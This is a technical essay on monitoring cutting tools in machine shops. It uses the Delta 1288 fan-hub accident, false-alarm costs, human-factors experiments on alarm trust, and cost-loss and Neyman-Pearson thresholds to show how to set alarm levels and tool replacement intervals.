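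The NTSB concluded that the drill broke or deteriorated in the hole that failed, while packed chips briefly kept coolant from part of the wall. Nobody recorded this at the time, so the NTSB inferred it from the metal, which had reached at least 650 °C, absorbed oxygen and become hard and brittle. The wall had a row of tiny parallel cracks and contained iron, including one iron-rich particle, which suggested that the drill had left material there.

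Volvo then bored the hole in two steps and honed it, grinding the wall smooth with an abrasive tool. This removed about 0.47 mm, almost twice what Pratt & Whitney's rule required. The damage was about 0.61 mm deep, so roughly 0.14 mm of altered metal stayed in the finished hole. The drilling damage was about 70 times as deep as the layer that Wei and colleagues measured at 0.3 mm of flank wear. The materials and operations differ, but the difference in depth suggests that a missed breakdown in a deep hole can be far worse than a missed worn edge.

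Several people then had a chance to catch the fault.

- At Volvo, an inspector used a process that colours titanium blue and shows altered metal as a different shade. He noted "manufacturing marks" in the very hole that later failed. The marks matched none of the six reference pictures of defects, and a further visual inspection passed the hub. When the NTSB repeated the blue process after the accident, the altered areas showed up dark blue.
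- In January 1992, after 4,456 flights, Delta inspected the hub visually. The crack was then about 2.5 mm deep, and the NTSB thinks it was probably not detectable with the tools used.
- In October 1995, after 12,693 flights, Delta applied a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. By then the crack measured about 35 mm along the surface. Reliability data put the chance of finding a crack that size above 95%, but the inspection missed it.

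The NTSB could not establish why the inspection missed the crack. Water left in the crack may have kept the dye out, or the inspector may have overlooked the dye's glow or dismissed it. Delta had never found a crack in this series of hub, and the inspector said it was very difficult to look into the deep holes.

The hub broke 1,142 flights later, after 13,835 of its approved 20,000 cycles. A cycle is one flight, from engine start to shutdown. The fracture surface had about 12,900 fine lines from crack growth, close to one for each flight, so the crack had been growing almost since the hub entered service in 1990. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the fracture of the hub, which resulted from Delta's failure to detect a crack that had begun in the drilling damage. It listed insufficient backup inspections as a contributing factor.

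The accident supports the premises about repair and inspection more than the one about continued cutting, because the drilling was over within moments and the damage grew in flight. If a correct alarm had led Volvo to reject the hub while it still had it, the loss would have been one hub. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Delta Air Lines Flight 1288, N927DA*, Volvo was scrapping about 11% of these hubs at the time, so one more would have been an ordinary loss.

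The FAA also lists a similar engine whose fan hub broke on a Pan American Boeing 727 at Miami in 1982, after a crack had started in an area of abusive machining. A 1997 industry summary attributed about a quarter of cracks and similar events in engine rotors to manufacturing faults introduced after forging. That share includes all such faults, so worn or broken tools must account for less. The FAA's audit after the Pensacola accident found that neither Volvo nor Pratt & Whitney could produce samples of metal cut just before a tool was due for resharpening, so neither could show how the drills affected the hole at their bluntest.

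No learned monitor was involved in the accident, and the investigation does not show that one would have prevented it. An alarm helps only if someone then rejects the part, and the note about marks in the right hole did not lead to that. Breakage is also an imperfect sign of damage. After the accident, Volvo drilled more than 300 test holes to reproduce the fault. In eight of them it ran drills without coolant until they broke or broke down. Only two of the eight holes had altered metal, and in one of those the metal resembled that in the accident hub. A perfect breakage monitor would have raised eight correct alarms, six of them on holes without altered metal.

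## What false alarms cost, and when they matter more than misses

After a false alarm, the tool is still good and the part usually is too, so most of the cost is lost time. The amount of time lost depends on whether anyone is there to restart the machine.

### What one false alarm costs

- The stop. The machine makes nothing while it waits, and an operator who looks after several machines may not come at once.
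- The check. The operator opens the guard, clears away chips and fluid, examines the edge and restarts the program, sometimes partway through an operation.
- The tool. Small amounts of wear are hard to judge by eye, so a cautious operator may throw away a good tool. Shops already waste tools in this way when they change them early to be safe, which Hill (2020), in *Optimisation of tool life through novel data acquisition and decision making techniques*, puts at 5 to 10% of spending on cutting tools.
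- The part. If the feed stops while a finishing tool is touching the surface, the tool can leave a mark there. This hardly matters on a rough face, but on a finished one it may mean rework or scrap.
- Idle hours. If the alarm comes during an unattended shift, the machine stands still until someone arrives.

Idle time can be the largest cost of a false alarm. Suppose time on the machine that makes 60 brackets an hour at $4 each is worth $60 an hour. If an operator clears a false alarm in six minutes, the stop costs $6, plus a few dollars if the tool is thrown away. If the same alarm stops the machine at 10 pm and the operator returns at 6 am, the eight idle hours cost $480.

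A missed broken drill on that machine costs at most $8 if a gauge checks every bracket. The machine would also stand idle until morning, but a correct alarm would have stopped it for just as long. One false alarm at night therefore costs as much as 60 misses. Without the gauge, the machine could make 480 bad brackets by morning, worth $1,920, and the miss would cost four times as much as the false alarm. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a factory may give priority to avoiding false alarms when they cause direct waste and a second inspection catches the misses.

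Today's Machining World, a trade magazine, raises the possibility of a machine that loads a new tool when it senses a bad one, instead of shutting down. A false alarm would then cause a short tool change rather than an idle night, and someone could check the old tool in the morning and put it back. Automatic replacement suits wear better than breakage, because a new tool can break on pieces that the old one left in the part.

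### Jobs that run for days

*A new versatile in-process monitoring system for milling* (Ritou, Garnier and colleagues, 2006) makes the strongest case against false alarms. Ritou and colleagues consider moulds, dies and aircraft parts, which shops make singly or in small batches. One part can take several days to machine, including hours when the operators are off duty. To keep such jobs from stopping too often, they write, "no false alarms can be allowed". The monitor must also work from the first part, because a shop that makes only one cannot run trial cuts to train the monitor on a normal signal.

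Ritou and colleagues tested three published indicators of breakage, each of which compares the forces on the teeth of a milling cutter. A damaged tooth passes load to the next one, so a sudden difference between the forces suggests breakage. Their developers had presented the indicators as unaffected by changes in cutting conditions, but most earlier experiments in the field used a simple straight path, often at cutting speeds below 40 metres per minute. Ritou and colleagues milled a pocket in aluminium alloy at 650 metres per minute, along a zigzag path with sharp turns.

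The machine slowed down at the sharp turns, so each tooth took a thinner chip. The teeth of a real cutter never stick out by exactly the same amount, and with such thin chips some teeth hardly cut at all. The indicators reacted as if a tooth had broken. They gave about six false alarms on each level of the pocket, or about 60 for the whole ten-level part. The team concluded that operators would soon switch such a monitor off.

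Their own method estimates how far each tooth sticks out relative to the others. For one tooth, the estimate stayed at 35 ± 5 micrometres over a wide range of feeds and widths of cut. When the estimate starts to change, the method pauses monitoring, typically for about 0.1 seconds, and then compares the new value with the old one. It was monitoring for 90% of the machining time. The pauses need not cause misses, since a tooth that breaks during one should still give a different estimate afterwards. No tool broke in these tests, so they show that the method raises no false alarms on a good tool but not how often it misses a broken one. The method also needs a few calibration cuts on a spare piece of the same material.

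The rule against false alarms rests on an empty workshop and on a machine that can only stop and wait. It also assumes that the lost nights cost more than the parts the monitor would save. Suppose a part is worth $20,000, a tool breaks on 2% of jobs, a missed break scraps the part, and the monitor catches 90% of breaks in time. On average the monitor saves

0.02 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $360 per job

If each false alarm leaves the machine idle overnight at a cost of $800, the monitor pays for itself only if it raises fewer than 0.45 false alarms per job, or about one every two jobs. Sixty per job would be far too many. For a part worth $200,000, the limit rises to 4.5. A requirement of no false alarms is therefore close to right for the cheaper part but too strict for the more expensive one.

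This arithmetic may explain why Kelly and O'Donnell reach nearly the opposite rule for an aircraft engine part made of Inconel, a nickel alloy. Such a workpiece typically costs several orders of magnitude more than the tool, so they would tolerate some false alarms if the monitor misses no breakage. For a cheap cast-iron pump housing in mass production, they would usually accept some missed breakages, as long as the machine stays safe and the total downtime from missed breakages and false alarms is as low as possible. They agree with Ritou and colleagues, though, that shops must avoid false stoppages where no operator is present.

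A monitor can also cost more than it saves when its false alarm rate looks tolerable. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated break-even false alarm rates for monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems to be failing at its task. In one setting, a monitor that caught every failure on time would have broken even at a false alarm rate of about 10%. A real monitor with a rate of 9.68% did not break even, because it missed some failures and caught others late.

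### Monitors that users switched off

In about 2007, Kelly and O'Donnell collected earlier findings from factories. Byrne and colleagues reported in 1995 that users had switched off a large percentage of monitoring systems. In 1999 Ketteler found that fewer than 30% of machine-tool makers and 40% of users were satisfied with the monitors then on sale. The main complaints were false alarms and missed breakages. Users also found the systems too complicated to operate, the rules too simple and the sensors inadequate.

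Kelly and O'Donnell say in their abstract that users switched off "a majority" of monitors, but give no count. They also mention a 2000 thesis whose tests at users' plants showed that better set-up, training and use would have prevented a large percentage of the false alarms in one drilling operation.

These findings describe the rule-based monitors of the 1990s, with their fixed limits and taught envelopes, and no survey since 2020 appears to have repeated Ketteler's question for machine-learning monitors. More recent evidence is weaker. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* lists loss of trust in the detector among the costs of errors but does not measure it. Sandvik Coromant names few false alarms as something that sets competitors apart and says that needless stops incur "huge costs", but it sells monitoring systems and so has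 an interest in saying this. In the trade-magazine column *Using Machine and Process Alarms*, Walton asks whether short-handed shifts ever shut alarms off entirely, which suggests that readers know the practice but does not show how common it is.

### How false alarms turn into misses

A monitor that someone has switched off misses every broken tool. Its detection rate on a test bench therefore matters only for the time when it is running and people act on it:

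effective detection = detection rate × share of time in which the monitor is on and people act on its alarms

Suppose one monitor detects 98% of broken tools but raises so many false alarms that operators switch it off or ignore it half the time. It then effectively detects 0.98 × 0.5 = 49% of broken tools. Another detects only 90%, but operators trust it and act on it 95% of the time, so it effectively detects 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Out of 1,000 broken tools, 510 would go unaddressed with the first monitor and 145 with the second. The first would be better only if operators kept it on and acted on it more than 87% of the time.

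The formula assumes that tools break as often when the monitor is off as when it is on. If operators switch it off for rough cuts, where false alarms are common and tools are more likely to break, the true figure is lower. If they check the tool after each alarm and dismiss only the false ones, the true figure is higher.

On many machines an alarm stops the cut automatically, but the operator can still in effect ignore it by restarting without looking at the tool, widening the limits or turning the monitor off.

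*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to what it calls the fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. The many false alarms that follow can reduce operators' trust, so that they respond more slowly or less often. Lowering a threshold to prevent misses can therefore lead to more of them, and a threshold based only on the costs of the two errors ignores this effect.

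### Experiments on unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered either nearly all or nearly none.

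If machine operators behaved this way, a monitor's effective detection rate would be its detection rate times the share of its alarms that are true. For the earlier monitor, with a 95% detection rate and 22% of its alarms true, that is about 21%.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. An alarm system checked containers of the finished product while the participants also did other work. In every condition, the system detected 80% of bad containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. They varied the share of bad containers so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

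| Experiment | People | Could they check an alarm? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored it |

In the first experiment, when 10% of alarms were true, people answered only about 16% of alarms in the second half of the session. They could not tell true alarms from false ones, so an 80% detection rate became an effective rate of about 13%. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of all alarms.

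Ignoring the alarms was reasonable because both kinds of error lost the same number of points, and when 10% of alarms were true, a person who ignored them all was right 90% of the time. An operator who ignores a monitor whose alarms are usually false may be reasoning the same way, although in a factory a miss can cost far more than a false alarm.

The problem almost disappeared when people could check the alarms. In the second experiment, they checked nearly all of them even when nine in ten were false, and nobody in the groups with the fewest true alarms ignored more than 90% of alarms. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. But when people were given another task as well, three of the 12 in the group with 10% true alarms ignored more than 90% of alarms.

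A machine operator can usually check a tool, but checking takes minutes rather than seconds and stops the cut, and other machines may be waiting. The fourth experiment is probably the closest match to this situation. All four experiments used short sessions with students, who had less experience than operators and less at stake.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms and misses directly. They asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and two groups had aids that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials, one making only false alarms and the other only misses.

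| Aid | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds |
| None | 0.82 seconds |
| Misses only | 0.88 seconds |
| False alarms only | 1.91 seconds |

People with the aid that raised false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as people with no aid. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those whose aid missed failures. Their performance on the joystick task suffered even while the aid was silent, although the two faulty aids did not differ significantly in their effect on that task. The groups had only about eight people each, and failures occurred in half of the trials, far more often than tools break.

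However, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most studies in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks. An earlier study found that misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts when the errors were easy to see. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes a continuing dispute over whether false alarms make people ignore weather warnings, and cites an experiment in which the effect was very small.

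Hospitals provide field evidence of how people respond to alarms they work with every day. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false, and reports that nurses ignored alarms or wrongly turned them off. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms, and to 46.9% after the hospital introduced a manual on handling them. Both response rates include false alarms, so the nurses may have responded effectively to a larger share of the true ones.

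Based on their results, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when people cannot check alarms and more than half are true, since people would follow nearly all of them anyway. If fewer of these alarms are true and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring people to respond to every one. When people can check alarms, they recommend making the check easy and keeping the workload moderate. A tool monitor could make checking easier by showing a camera image of the cutting edge on the operator's screen, so the operator need not open the guard.

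## Finding the alarm threshold from the costs of the two errors

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants lost the same number of points for either kind of error. In a machine shop, the two errors rarely cost the same, and the ratio of their costs determines how likely a bad tool must be before a monitor should stop the machine.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives a calibrated probability p that the tool is bad, so that, for example, the tool is bad in about 20% of the cases where p is 20%. The machine can either stop for a check or keep cutting.

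- Stopping costs C, whether or not the tool is bad. C covers the lost machine time, the operator's time and sometimes a new tool.
- Cutting on costs nothing if the tool is good. If the tool is bad, it costs L, the loss that stopping would have avoided.

Over many cases with the same p, stopping costs C each time and cutting on costs p × L on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p × L > C, or

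p > C / L

This fraction is the cost-loss ratio. Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that weather forecasters have used it since the early twentieth century for decisions such as when to grit a road.

The threshold can differ greatly between jobs, as the cast-iron pump housing and the Inconel engine part show. Kelly and O'Donnell give no amounts for them, so we assume C = €20 and L = €100 for the pump housing, and C = €200 and L = €50,000 for the engine part. The pump shop should stop when the probability of a bad tool exceeds 20%. The engine shop should stop when it exceeds 0.4%, even though the odds at that threshold are 249 to 1 that the tool is good.

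Machine-learning texts usually write the rule differently:

threshold = false alarm cost / (false alarm cost + net miss cost)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets this out for classifiers in general. A miss costs L, and a hit, like a false alarm, stops the machine and costs C. The net cost of a miss is therefore L − C, and the threshold is C / (C + (L − C)), which is C / L as before.

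A hit costs money too. If the pump shop counted hits as free, it would get an alarm threshold of 20 / (20 + 100), or 17%, instead of 20%. Elkan found the same kind of mistake in the cost table of a public dataset on bank loans. The table listed a cost for refusing a good borrower but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

In *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to turning tools. Their model predicted how rough the workpiece would become as the tool wore, and they counted a workpiece as spoiled if its roughness exceeded 0.9 micrometres. They set the cost of a spoiled workpiece at 1, a new tool at 0.25 and an inspection at 0.05, so the rule was to replace the tool once the probability of a spoiled workpiece reached 25%. The system inspected a tool only when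 the risk justified it. On three tools this took five inspections, against ten at regular intervals, and cut the cost of monitoring by 37%. However, the test covered only three tools, and Clarkson and colleagues chose the costs by hand. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework*, a 2026 paper on approving manufacturing processes, uses the same threshold to decide when the risk of a failed process is low enough to accept.

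### Finding the point on the ROC curve

H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. Lowering the alarm threshold moves the monitor along its ROC curve, from the bottom left, where it never raises an alarm, towards the top right, where it always does.

With a base rate s, the average cost of an operation is

s × L − s × H × (L − C) + (1 − s) × F × C

The first term is what the shop would pay with no monitor. Each hit saves L − C, and each false alarm adds C. Points on the graph with the same average cost lie on a straight line, as Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show. Its slope is

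slope = [(1 − s) / s] × [C / (L − C)]

The cheapest point on the curve is where the highest line of that slope touches it. In Provost and Fawcett's example, there are five good cases for every bad one. If the two errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the best point is near the bottom left, where false alarms are few. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best point is much further to the right.

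If tools break in 1.5% of operations, the slope is 16.4 for the pump shop and 0.26 for the engine shop. One more percentage point of false alarms is therefore worth accepting only if detection rises by more than 16.4 points in the pump shop, or more than 0.26 points in the engine shop.

### What a monitor is worth to each shop

A shop without a monitor can still choose between never stopping and stopping to check the tool at every operation. Kelly and O'Donnell suggested judging tool monitors by how much they improve on the cheaper of these two policies, using a score that Richardson had developed for weather forecasts:

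V = (cost without a monitor − cost with it) / (cost without a monitor − cost with a perfect one)

A perfect monitor scores 1. A score of 0 means that the monitor saves nothing, and a negative score means that it costs more than it saves. With a = C / L, the score becomes

V = [min(a, s) − F(1 − s)a + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

where min(a, s) is the smaller of the two numbers.

The earlier monitor had a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. In 20,000 operations, it missed tool wear 15 times and raised 1,270 alarms, 985 of them false. Its cost to the two shops is shown below.

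| | Pump housing | Engine part |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss ratio | 20% | 0.4% |
| Never stopping | €30,000 | €15,000,000 |
| Stopping at every operation | €400,000 | €4,000,000 |
| Using the monitor | €26,900 | €1,004,000 |
| Using a perfect monitor | €6,000 | €60,000 |
| Value V | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The pump shop gets very little from the monitor. If the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, the cost rises to €30,840, V falls to about −0.04, and the shop would save money by switching the monitor off. This happens because obeying alarms saves money, on average, only if the share of alarms that are true is higher than C / L, which is 20% for the pump shop. That share is 22% at a 5% false alarm rate but only 19% at 6%. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an equivalent test, that H / F must exceed the slope of the equal-cost lines. The slope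 is 16.4 for the pump shop, and H / F falls from 19 to 15.8.

The engine shop's alternative is to check every tool, so the monitor helps only if the shop can safely skip the check when there is no alarm. The monitor gives no alarm in 18,730 operations, and the tool is broken in 15 of them, or 0.08%. That is well under 0.4%, so the shop saves money by continuing to cut when there is no alarm.

At this setting, the monitor is worth having for any shop with a cost-loss ratio between 0.08% and 22%. Richardson shows that the value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it equals H − F, the true skill score. For this monitor that maximum is 0.90, and both shops get far less.

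Both shops can do better by moving the threshold. To see by how much, suppose the monitor's scores for good tools and for broken tools follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold produces the 95% and 5% above. The cost-loss rule then gives these settings.

| Setting | Alarm when p exceeds | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
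| Original | 1.5% | 95% | 5% | 15 | 985 | 0.13 (pump), 0.76 (engine) |
| Best for pump housing | 20% | 79% | 0.6% | 64 | 124 | 0.68 |
| Best for engine part | 0.4% | 98% | 11% | 6 | 2,119 | 0.82 |

The pump shop gets five times the value from the same classifier when it sets the alarm threshold to detect only 79% of broken tools. This is the right choice for the shop, although that detection rate would look poor in a research paper.

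Kelly and O'Donnell want monitors to give probabilities instead of only an alarm or silence, because a shop with unusual costs cannot correct a threshold that the supplier has fixed. Weather forecasts show the same effect. In Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 gets 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting whenever the forecast probability is 10% or more, and gets no value by waiting for 50%.

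### Getting L and C right

L is only the loss that stopping would avoid, which can be much smaller than the value of the part. Suppose a breaking tool gouges the engine part before the alarm sounds. The €50,000 is then lost whether or not the machine stops. If stopping still saves €1,000 of further damage to the tool holder and the next tool, the cost-loss ratio is 200 / 1,000, or 20%, the same as for the pump housing. A monitor that responds too late should therefore raise far fewer alarms than one that responds in time to save the part. At the original setting, its value drops from 0.76 to 0.13.

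The threshold also depends on the rest of the shop. For the machine that makes 60 brackets an hour, it depends on whether a gauge checks every bracket and whether an operator is there.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Loss if the drill is broken and the machine runs on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, gauge | $480 | $488 (two brackets, then the same idle night) | 98% |
| Night, no gauge | $480 | $1,920 | 25% |
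| Day, gauge | $6 | $14 | 43% |
| Day, one bracket measured an hour | $6 | Up to $246 | 2.4% or more |

When a gauge is in use at night, the monitor should stop the machine only if it is nearly certain that the tool is worn. This is close to switching the monitor off until morning, and it is cheaper.

Costs can also change within a job. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so each transaction needs its own threshold. A block of titanium worth €1,000 may be worth €20,000 after thirty hours of machining. If a stop costs €200 throughout, the threshold should fall from 20% at the start of the job to 1% at the end.

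The rule also treats each decision as final, but a monitor that judges the tool every second can wait for the next reading. Waiting makes sense if the next reading is likely to settle the matter and little can go wrong in the meantime, as with slow wear on a roughing tool, but much less sense after a suspected breakage. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, a November 2026 paper, compares fault detectors by a cost per window of signal, and one detector beats its closest rival only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed window. The paper warns that real costs depend instead on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms add anything.

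Many shops do not know what these errors cost them. *A Multi-State Diagnosis and Prognosis Framework with Feature Learning* (2018), a paper on tool monitoring, calls misclassification costs "essentially unknown" in practice and says that earlier studies usually found them by trial and error. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking package `scores`, describes real cost-loss figures as almost non-existent, partly because companies keep them secret.

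A rough estimate of C and L is much better than none, because the cost curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. With the bell curves above, the pump shop gets a value of 0.68 at its correct threshold of 20%, and it would still get 0.65 at 10% or 40%. A threshold that is wrong by a factor of two loses little of the value, while the original setting, wrong by a factor of thirteen, loses most of it.

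### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule fails if the monitor's score is not a calibrated probability. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of good and broken tools, because they have so few broken ones, and then use it where 1.5% of tools are broken. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. By that formula, a score of 0.9 from this classifier means only a 12% probability that the tool is broken. The pump shop should set its threshold at a score of 0.94, and the engine shop at 0.21. If they used 0.2 and 0.004 instead, both would get far too many false alarms.

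Engineers can recalibrate the scores or pick whichever threshold costs least on test data. The scores tutorial does the second for a stretch of British motorway where gritting cost £20,000 a night and an untreated frost £160,000, a cost-loss ratio of 12.5%. Using made-up forecast probabilities, it finds that the best threshold is 10% rather than 12.5%, because the probabilities are slightly off. For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 30%, acting at 30% gives a value of 0.51, and the best threshold gives 0.65. This method needs test data with the same proportion of good and bad cases as the real job, and enough bad cases to tell one threshold from another.

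If false alarms make operators ignore true ones, each false alarm costs more than C, so the best threshold lies above C / L even when the scores are calibrated.

### When a cap on misses is better

The rule minimises average cost, so it treats a 1 in 250 chance of losing €50,000 as equal to a certain loss of €200. A large manufacturer can accept that, but a small shop that might not survive the loss of one part cannot. Richardson notes that such risk-averse users, probably the majority, will act at probabilities below C / L.

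Stephenson calculated how far the best alarm setting moves when a user cares more about an unusually bad run than about the average loss. The example has 30 forecasts of an event with a 1 in 30 chance each time and a cost-loss ratio of 10%. The average total loss was lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, while the loss that only a small share of runs would exceed was lowest at 23%. In this example, a user who mainly fears a bad run should therefore accept almost three times as many false alarms.

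The rule is even harder to apply when a failure could injure someone, because someone has to put a price on the injury. If the engine shop sets L at €10 million for a part whose failure could kill, its threshold becomes 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. No classifier trained on a few dozen broken tools can tell a probability of 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 5,000. With C at €200 and the original setting, checking the tool at every operation also becomes cheaper than relying on the monitor once L passes about €250,000.

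The alternative is to cap the miss rate and choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is much worse than the reverse. The cap can instead apply to false alarms, which is closer to what Ritou and colleagues want for unattended jobs.

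If the threshold is set so that the miss rate in the available data just meets the cap, the true miss rate can still exceed it. Tong and colleagues set the threshold this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, with a cap of 5% on the error they wanted to limit, and only about half of the resulting classifiers kept their true error rate under 5%. Their method sorts the scores of cases held back from training and sets the threshold with a margin, so that the true rate exceeds the cap only with a small, chosen probability.

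A shop may want to cap both error rates, but if the scores of good and broken tools overlap too much, no threshold can satisfy both caps. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, address this by letting the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. In a shop, those cases would go to an operator or a camera, much as Chen and colleagues' system refers low-confidence cases to a person. The guarantee covers only the cases the classifier decides, so it holds for the shop as a whole only if someone checks the others. On an unattended night shift, the machine would have to stop for each undecided case.

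On the bell curves used above, each cap also implies one ratio of L to C, even if nobody states it.

| Cap on the miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms in 20,000 operations | Implied loss from one bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 985 | 67 stops |
| 1% | 17% | About 3,300 | About 620 stops |
| 0.1% | 42% | About 8,300 | About 7,600 stops |

If a stop costs €200, a 1% cap implies a cost of about €124,000 for each broken tool. Engineers can agree on a cap and test it without pricing an injury, but a cap does not account for the base rate. If tools start to break three times as often, a monitor that still meets its cap lets through three times as many broken tools.

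The cost-loss rule is better for scrap and downtime, because both have a price and a shop can absorb the occasional loss. A cap makes more sense where a miss could injure someone and nothing later would catch it. But a strict cap can make the monitor little better than checking every tool. With a cap of 0.1%, this monitor stops 42% of good operations.

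## Changing tools on an imperfect wear estimate

The cost-loss rule applies to a tool that may be bad now. With gradual wear, every tool will need changing eventually, so the shop also has to decide when. Most shops change tools after a set time or number of parts.

### Changing tools on a schedule

Equeter, Ducobu and Dehombreux (2020), in *Cutting Tools Replacement*, describe three ways shops decide when to change a tool. A machinist may notice that the cut sounds different or that the surface looks poor. The shop may change the tool after a set cutting time found in trial cuts. Shops rarely rely on a tool monitor. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling* (2024) similarly describes supplier recommendations and manual expertise as the main guides.

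Changing tools on a fixed schedule needs no sensors, and anyone can do it. However, nominally identical tools do not last equally long. Equeter and colleagues write that inserts, materials and operations vary so much that fixed replacement times are either extremely conservative or late enough to cause scrap.

Shops mostly change tools too early. In a 2020 survey reported by Fraunhofer IPT, a German institute for production technology, engineers who work with tool and die makers estimated that about 30% of tool life goes unused. This is far above Hill's figure of 5 to 10% of tool spending. The waste is probably larger on expensive parts. According to *Using machine learning for cutting tool condition monitoring and prediction* (2023), which covers the milling of tungsten for fusion reactors, shops that machine critical parts often discard tools before they reach their wear limit.

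### Finding the best interval

Reliability engineers call the usual policy age replacement. The shop changes the tool at age T, or when it fails if that comes first. Its average cost is

cost per minute = [planned cost × chance of surviving to T + failure cost × chance of failing before T] / expected running time

The planned cost covers a new edge and a short stop, and the failure cost adds scrap, damage and a longer stop. The expected running time is a little shorter than T because some tools fail early. ReliaWiki's *Optimum Replacement Time Example* gives the formula in this form.

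Suppose tool life follows a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, with a shape of 7 and a scale of 21.4 minutes. The chance that a tool survives to t minutes is then

exp(−(t / 21.4)^7)

Tools last 20 minutes on average, and nearly two thirds last between 17 and 23 minutes. If a planned change costs €10, the formula gives these results.

| Change the tool at | Tools that fail first | Average life unused | Cost per minute if a failure costs €100 | Cost per minute if a failure costs €1,000 |
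|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 minutes | 0.2% | 57% | €1.18 | €1.36 |
| 12 minutes | 1.7% | 40% | €0.97 | €2.26 |
| 14 minutes | 5% | 31% | €1.04 | €4.28 |
| 19 minutes | 35% | 10% | €2.31 | €19.87 |
| Only on failure | 100% | 0% | €5.00 | €49.95 |

The best interval is about 12 minutes if a failure costs 10 times as much as a planned change, and 8.6 minutes if it costs 100 times as much. Both are far below the average life, so it can be right to leave some tool life unused. With these tools, leaving 30% unused is cheapest if a failure costs a little over four times as much as a planned change.

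Vagnorius, whose doctoral thesis *Reliability of metal cutting tools* (2010) applied age replacement to cutting tools, found that machining handbooks give formulas for the planned cost but that no good model existed for the failure cost. In the table, a shop that underestimates the failure cost and changes tools at 12 minutes when failures really cost €1,000 pays 67% more than it needs to. A shop that overestimates it and changes at 8.6 minutes when failures cost €100 pays only 22% more. A shop that is unsure of its failure cost should therefore change tools early.

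Vagnorius also proposes choosing the longest interval that keeps the chance of failure under a set level, which doesn't require a failure cost as an input. With the tools above, a 1% limit gives 11 minutes and a 0.1% limit gives 8 minutes. Like a cap on the miss rate, this limit still implies a cost for a failure.

Age replacement works only if tools become more likely to fail as they age. With a Weibull shape of 1, the chance of failure is the same in every minute, so a new tool is no safer than an old one and an early change only wastes money. Breakage from sudden overloads follows this pattern, and Vagnorius models it separately from wear. Scheduled changes can limit failures from wear but do little against random breakage, which needs a monitor.

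The formula also assumes that the shop notices a failure at once. If a worn finishing tool keeps cutting until the next planned change, the failure cost grows with the time left before that change.

### What a wear estimate adds

Under a schedule, the shop changes every tool as if it wore at the average rate. With a monitor, the shop can estimate whether a particular tool is wearing quickly or slowly, but it then needs a rule for deciding when to change the tool. Koutas and Straub (2025) warn in *Leaf It to Renewal* that a common rule can perform poorly. Under that rule, the shop changes the tool when its chance of failing before the next opportunity to change it exceeds the cost of a planned change divided by the cost of a failure.

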